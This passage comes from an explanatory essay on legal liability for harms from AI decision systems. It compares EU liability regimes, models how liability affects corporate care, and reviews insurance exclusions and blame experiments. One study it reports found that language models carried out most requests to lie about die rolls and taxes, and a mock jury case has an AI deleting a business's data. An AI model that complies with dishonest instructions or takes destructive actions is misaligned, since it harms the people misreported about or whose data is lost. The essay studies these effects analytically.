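Another reason the translator can't claim against the bank is that, although it made the decision, it is not a manufacturer. It didn't build the program, put its name on it or substantially modify it. Even if the bank had written the program itself and so counted as a manufacturer, she would receive nothing for the interest. The outcome might change if the refusal had made her clinically depressed, since medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, but she would then have to persuade a court that the public expects a credit score to protect people's mental health.

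She can still use data protection law, discrimination law and national negligence rules, which the directive leaves unchanged. The AI Liability Directive would have made some of those claims easier to prove. Parliament's plan would have helped her more, because the bank would have had to prove that it took care, though her €2,900 loss might have been too small to qualify.

| | Parliament's draft (2020) | AI Liability Directive (2022) | Revised Product Liability Directive (2024) |
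|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The Commission never proposed it | The Commission withdrew it | In force; covers products released from 9 December 2026 |
| Who pays | Operators | Whoever was at fault | Manufacturers, importers and sometimes distributors |
| Must the company be at fault? | No for listed systems; otherwise courts presume fault | Yes | No, but the product must be defective |
| Whole loss? | Up to the caps for listed systems | As national law provides | Yes, for the kinds of harm covered |
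| Main excuses | Force majeure; due care if the system is unlisted | Due care; no causal link | No defect; a defect nobody could have discovered |
| Contract terms that limit the victim's claim | Void | Left to national law | Void |
| The bus driver | The hospital pays, unless the tool is unlisted and the hospital proves due care | Must prove that the hospital or developer was at fault | The developer pays in full |
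| The translator | Perhaps, if her loss is serious enough | Must prove that the bank or developer was at fault | Nothing |

### Objections from both sides

Bertolini mainly objects that the new directive does not really impose strict liability. Deciding how much safety people could expect from a product is much like deciding how much care its maker should have taken, and the victim still needs an expensive lawsuit to settle the question. Few people used the 1985 directive, and the revision keeps some of the features that put them off. For example, it doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself, which may be the largest loss when an autonomous machine wrecks itself. Bertolini also fears that companies will respond to disclosure orders by burying victims in documents. Courts can demand that the evidence be presented clearly, which partly addresses this concern.

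Bertolini has a different worry about Article 10(4). Its main terms are so vague that one judge might make a company pay on little more than proof of an injury, while another dismisses the same claim. Companies can't easily insure against a risk that depends on the judge. Bertolini would make a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system and let that operator recover the money from its suppliers afterwards. Victims would know whom to sue, and companies could include the cost of insurance in their prices. The argument rests on compensation and predictability because Bertolini doubts that liability does much to make companies careful.

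Lawyers who defend manufacturers dislike the same provision because it may be too generous to victims. Lanphear and colleagues object that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulties of proof might be enough. They doubt the directive permits this, because it mostly forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. They expect claimants to sue in whichever country has the most favourable rules until courts settle the question. They also warn that many European defendants have never had to compile evidence for an opponent.

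Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria with an AI coding tool and is about to release an app to outside testers, thinks the new product rules will matter more to small developers than the AI Act. A one-person firm whose app destroys a customer's family photos now faces liability without fault and without a cap. Parliament's draft would have limited payments for listed systems and required insurance. The directive does neither, so someone harmed by a small firm's product may win in court and still go unpaid because the firm lacks the money.

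The complaint about vagueness seems justified, since the bus driver's case depended on whether 70 percent counts as "likely". Court rulings should gradually clarify the meaning. Member states must publish their final appeal judgments under the directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, but the first judgments are probably years away.

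## Would full liability make companies more careful? The economics and the experiments

Economists are usually more hopeful than Bertolini that liability makes companies careful. They treat damages as a price on harm and expect companies that have to pay it to do less harm. How well this works depends on how much of the price a company actually pays, which in turn depends on courts, insurers and jurors.

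### How much care, and how much of the activity

The standard account is Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which compares how well the two rules reduce losses from accidents. It distinguishes how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does. For example, an employer with a screening program can take more care by testing the scores, or reduce its activity by using the program for fewer vacancies.

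In the usual notation, a company spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm an accident causes. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the total of spending on care and expected harm.

Suppose a company's program is expected to do $10 million of harm a year, and a review team costing $2 million would cut this to $5 million. Hiring the team would lower the combined cost of harm and review from $10 million to $7 million. A strictly liable company pays all of that cost itself, so it hires the team.

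Under negligence, a court asks whether the company should have hired the team. American courts often use the Hand formula. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that, under this formula, conduct is negligent if the expected harm outweighs the cost of avoiding it. The team would have prevented $5 million of harm for $2 million, so a company that didn't hire it would be negligent and owe at least that $5 million. The company therefore hires the team, as it would under full liability. If courts apply both rules perfectly, companies are equally careful under either.

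A strictly liable company pays for the $5 million of harm that remains, but under negligence a careful company leaves it with the victims. If the program saves $4 million a year in recruiters' wages, a company under negligence spends $2 million on the team, comes out $2 million ahead and keeps the program. But once the victims' losses are included, the program costs $3 million more than it saves. A strictly liable company would bear that loss, so it would drop the program or keep it only for the vacancies where it does little harm. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* makes the same point in general terms. A company that only has to be careful will expand an activity until doing more brings it no further benefit, although it should stop once the benefit of doing a little more equals the extra accident losses.

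Courts have generally reserved strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that they need not be uncommon. If he is right, companies can't object to strict liability on the ground that opaque algorithms are now common.

Opacity adds another argument for strict liability. Negligence works well only if a court can tell which precautions were worth taking. A court can easily find out whether a company had a review team, but it may be unable to tell whether a simpler model or different training data would have halved the harm. Under negligence, a company that expects courts to miss such a precaution has no legal reason to take it. A strictly liable company has a reason to look for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including those no judge would think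 of. *Acting with AI* (2026) prefers to judge fault by reconstructing what the person and the system planned to do together, but even it accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when that evidence is genuinely unavailable.

Shavell's 1980 model assumes that companies are indifferent between a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million and a certain loss of $1 million. It also leaves out the question of who should fairly bear a loss, and the cost of running the legal system. Strict liability would probably bring more lawsuits, though each might be cheaper because nobody would have to argue about whether the company was careless.

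### When the company pays only part of the harm

Companies often pay for only part of the harm they do. Many victims never learn that a program made a mistake about them, and proportionate liability limits each wrongdoer to its own share. The table shows what happens to the review team if the company pays for a third of the harm.

| | Cost without the team | Cost with the team | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
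| Everyone together | $10m | $2m + $5m = $7m | Hire the team |
| Company that pays for all the harm | $10m | $2m + $5m = $7m | Hire the team |
| Company that pays for a third of it | $3.33m | $2m + $1.67m = $3.67m | Do without |

Not hiring the team saves the company about $330,000 and costs its victims about $3.3 million. The company would hire the team only if it had to pay for more than 40 percent of the harm, because the team costs $2 million and would prevent $5 million in harm. A court can sometimes make up the difference with punitive damages. For example, if a company pays for only one harm in three, tripling each award restores its reason to be careful.

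### The process that the software replaces

Full liability can also backfire if it applies to software but not to the people it replaces. Suppose a bank's loan officers do $12 million of harm a year through carelessness and prejudice, but the bank pays only $4 million because most of the people they wrongly refuse can't prove anything. An opaque system would do $6 million of harm and cost the same to run. If the bank had to pay for all of the system's harm, keeping the loan officers would be $2 million a year cheaper, even though they do twice as much harm.

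| Rule | Bank pays if it keeps the officers | Bank pays if it uses the system | Bank chooses | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability for the system only | $4m | $6m | The officers | $12m |
| Full liability for both | $12m | $6m | The system | $6m |
| A third of the harm for both | $4m | $2m | The system | $6m |
| No liability for the system | $4m | $0 | The system | $6m |

Under the rule in the top row, the bank keeps a process that does twice as much harm. The bottom row gets a good result only by luck, since the bank would also have switched to a system that did $20 million of harm. Diamantis worries about this opposite mistake, in which companies automate too soon. Treating the two processes alike is what matters for the bank's choice, and low liability for both gives a better result here than high liability for one.

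The problem is smaller if the software is cheaper to run. If the system saved the bank more than $2 million a year in salaries, the bank would switch even under the rule in the top row. But the savings may be small where people still have to check much of the system's work. Making banks strictly liable for their loan officers' mistakes as well would remove the distortion, but it would change the law far more than a rule about software would.

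A rule that covered only opaque systems would also push companies towards transparent ones. Suppose a transparent system did $7 million of harm and the bank paid for a third of it, about $2.3 million. The bank would choose it over the opaque system, even though it would do $1 million more harm to the public. Someone who agrees with Martin that people should be able to govern important decisions might accept the extra harm, but someone who only wants less harm would not.

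### Victims who could have protected themselves

In the examples so far, only the company could prevent the harm. But suppose a design studio lets an AI agent tidy its files, and back-ups costing $200 a year would cut the studio's expected losses from $2,000 to $500. If the agent's developer had to pay for every lost file whether or not the studio had made back-ups, the studio would have no financial reason to make them. The usual solution is to reduce the award when the victim was careless, which is compatible with full responsibility. This reduction matters for people who use a system, but much less for people whom a system judges, such as the payroll clerk, who could do little beyond checking her CV for typing errors.

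No liability rule gives both sides a reason to limit their activity. Some harm remains even when everyone is careful, and whichever side doesn't pay for it has no reason to cut back. Choosing who should pay is easy with hiring software, since nobody wants people to apply for fewer jobs to spare employers the liability. The choice is harder with driver assistance, because drivers also decide how many miles to travel with it on.

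### Companies with too little to lose

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the $10 million of expected harm comes from a 10 percent chance each year of a $100 million disaster, and the review team would cut that chance to 5 percent. A start-up with $15 million in assets is legally liable for all the harm, but it can lose only $15 million, or 15 percent of it. The team would cut the start-up's expected loss by $750,000, from $1.5 million to $750,000, but would cost $2 million. Hiring the team would make financial sense only if the start-up had at least $40 million to lose.

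A large company can put itself in the same position by moving its software into a subsidiary with few assets. If a solvent deployer is also liable for the whole loss, victims can still collect, and the deployer has a reason to check that its supplier is safe and can pay its share. Otherwise the main remedy is compulsory insurance.

Insurance can preserve or remove a company's incentive to take care, depending on whether the premium reflects its precautions. If an insurer charges the company $10 million a year whether or not it has a review team, the premium gives it no reason to hire one. If having a team cuts the premium to $5 million, the company saves money by hiring one that costs less than $5 million a year. Setting premiums this way requires the insurer to judge which precautions work, which is difficult when the system is opaque.

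Many older insurance policies don't mention AI and so may cover losses it causes by default. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover a company whose logistics software fails and disrupts its supply chain. Another law firm, Fenwick, says insurers are adding explicit terms about AI, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as libel) arising from generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create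 "content or responses". The article contrasts this with AI that processes data and makes decisions. An ordinary credit-scoring model may therefore fall outside the exclusion, while a language model that reads CVs probably doesn't. Even without the exclusion, these policies would seldom pay for a lost job or loan, because that is neither an injury nor property damage.

An exclusion from the insurer Berkley goes much further. It applies to policies that insure directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money, and removes cover for any use, deployment or development of AI, which would include all decision software.

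It isn't clear how many companies have lost cover. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt the standard exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the excluded risks. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), one of the people who wrote the exclusions said he did not yet know how many insurers were using them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected them to spread rapidly, but said some insurers might prefer to charge more for AI risks because a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to customers.

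If insurance does become scarce, full liability will give large companies more reason to be careful, because they will pay all damages themselves. A small company will go bankrupt after a serious accident and leave its victims unpaid. A legislature could require insurance, but if no insurer will sell it, the requirement will amount to a ban on using opaque algorithms.

### Cheating through a machine

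Economic models assume that a company only weighs costs. But the people who run it also avoid some profitable wrongdoing because they would feel or look dishonest, and delegating to a machine may weaken that restraint. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

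| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The 597 participants in this study had no choice about delegating. In a second study, with 801 participants, about half of those who could delegate did so, and they cheated at similar rates.

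In the experiments, people cheated most when they could get a machine to lie without telling it to. A manager who tells a pricing program to maximise revenue is in much the same position as a participant turning the dial. Full liability seems well suited to this problem because a victim would not have to prove what the manager wanted, so a vague instruction would no longer protect the company. But the experiments didn't test whether people cheat less when they have to pay for the harm.

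In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They were about as likely to ask a machine to cheat as to ask a human. In this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. Forbidding the particular lie reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

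The stakes were tiny, nobody was acting for a company, and the models, such as GPT-4, are now old. Still, the results suggest that a company that replaces its staff with software also loses the employees who would have refused a dishonest order.

### Whether a machine shields the person behind it

Liability restrains companies only if people are willing to hold them liable. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of sexist hiring decisions. They based their scenarios on an abandoned Amazon program that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Participants were generally less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced.

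In the last study, 225 men in the United States and Canada read that women were suing the company. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its liability at 49 if an algorithm had rejected the women and 67 if a personnel specialist had. But they were asked whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination, so they had good reason to care about prejudice. Intent would not matter under full liability, or under existing rules on disparate impact, so the gap might shrink, though participants did not consider such a claim.

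Evidence about how a company built its program may also increase people's outrage. When participants in another study learned that the programmers worked for a notoriously sexist firm, they were as outraged by the algorithm's discrimination as by a human's. Expertise seems less likely to increase outrage. Among employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged when it discriminated.

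*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) measured punishment with real money. In Germany, 149 participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was a person for some and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

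After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received an average bonus of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to a person made no significant difference compared with doing the work oneself. The researchers did not directly test whether people treated the two kinds of delegation differently. The algorithm's protection was mild, since even people who failed received a bonus on average. Participants didn't seem to exploit this protection, as they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a person.

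Other experiments found that AI offered no extra protection from blame. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let 633 Americans spend points to punish people who had kept money for themselves instead of sharing it with a charity. Participants spent 5.41 points on average when the person had acted without advice. When someone had advised selfishness, they spent 4.35 points if the adviser was human and 4.33 if it was an AI. This suggests that a software recommendation may work as an excuse, but no better than a consultant's.

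Working with a machine can even increase the blame a person receives, as in a moral crumple zone. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, that described bank employees whose team had wrongly handled loans. Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was human. They thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four. Similarly, the experiments in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people judged an unfair division of money even less appropriate when a machine made it on someone's behalf.

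These results conflict partly because the experiments measured different things, from a program's prejudice to an employee's share of the blame. They suggest that people's reactions depend heavily on how the machine's role is described, which is a reason to prefer a rule that relies less on those reactions. They don't show that a machine reliably protects whoever uses it from blame.

### What jurors do with the machine's share of the blame

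*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a courtroom. In it, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two of four cases in which generative AI had caused unintended harm. In one case, an AI system deleted a business's data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending back-ups. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They were then told that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

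Thirty-six percent of jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. They differed in how they later handled its share of the fault. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. The table applies their revised verdicts to a loss of $100,000, assuming that the user has no money.

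| Revised fault of victim, company and user | Victim collects under proportionate liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The juror in the top row gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. The juror in the middle row increased everyone's share in proportion. The juror in the bottom row blamed the company less than before and blamed the victim and the user far more.

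Nguyen and colleagues call this shift of fault to victims and users "blame leakage". Of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, 73 percent showed leakage if the company should have absorbed the AI's entire share, and 27 percent did if jurors only had to keep everyone else's shares in proportion. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because whether the company should absorb the entire share is the question in dispute. Even 27 percent is large enough to matter to victims.

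Full liability would prevent some of this leakage, because the company would owe the whole loss however much fault a jury assigned to the user. But if the law still reduced a careless victim's award, the victim in the bottom row would lose $25,000 instead of $10,000, as under joint and several liability. To prevent that, a legislature would have to restrict when a jury may reduce the award, or tell jurors not to assign the victim any of the machine's share of the fault.

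Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would make two or more parties jointly and severally liable when they unintentionally cause one indivisible harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for spills of hazardous substances. The researchers accept that their rule could be costly for small AI companies. They also accept that it has no effect when the AI's share of the blame shifts only to the victim, as happened in 24 percent of the verdicts that had assigned it blame.

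The experiment gives some reassurance against the objection that jurors might invent a little fault to make a rich company pay for everything. In its last stage, some jurors learned about a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change what the victim received. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold for such a change, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of such a rule. Those who crossed it never mentioned the money. One raised the company's fault from 10 percent to exactly the 51 percent needed, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised the data would be safe, which the case description didn't say.

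The experiment offers limited reassurance because it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The jurors also decided alone, online, from a short description. They never heard a lawyer contrast a grieving family with a wealthy company, and they weren't told who could afford to pay.

In the review-team example, the narrower rule would work well if a court could tell that the company should have hired the team. A careless company could no longer count on paying for only a third of the harm, so it would hire the team. In the bank example, the rule would not discourage a switch to the safer system, because a careful bank would owe nothing for the harm that remained. But the people the system wrongly refused would bear that harm, and the bank would have no reason to use the system less.
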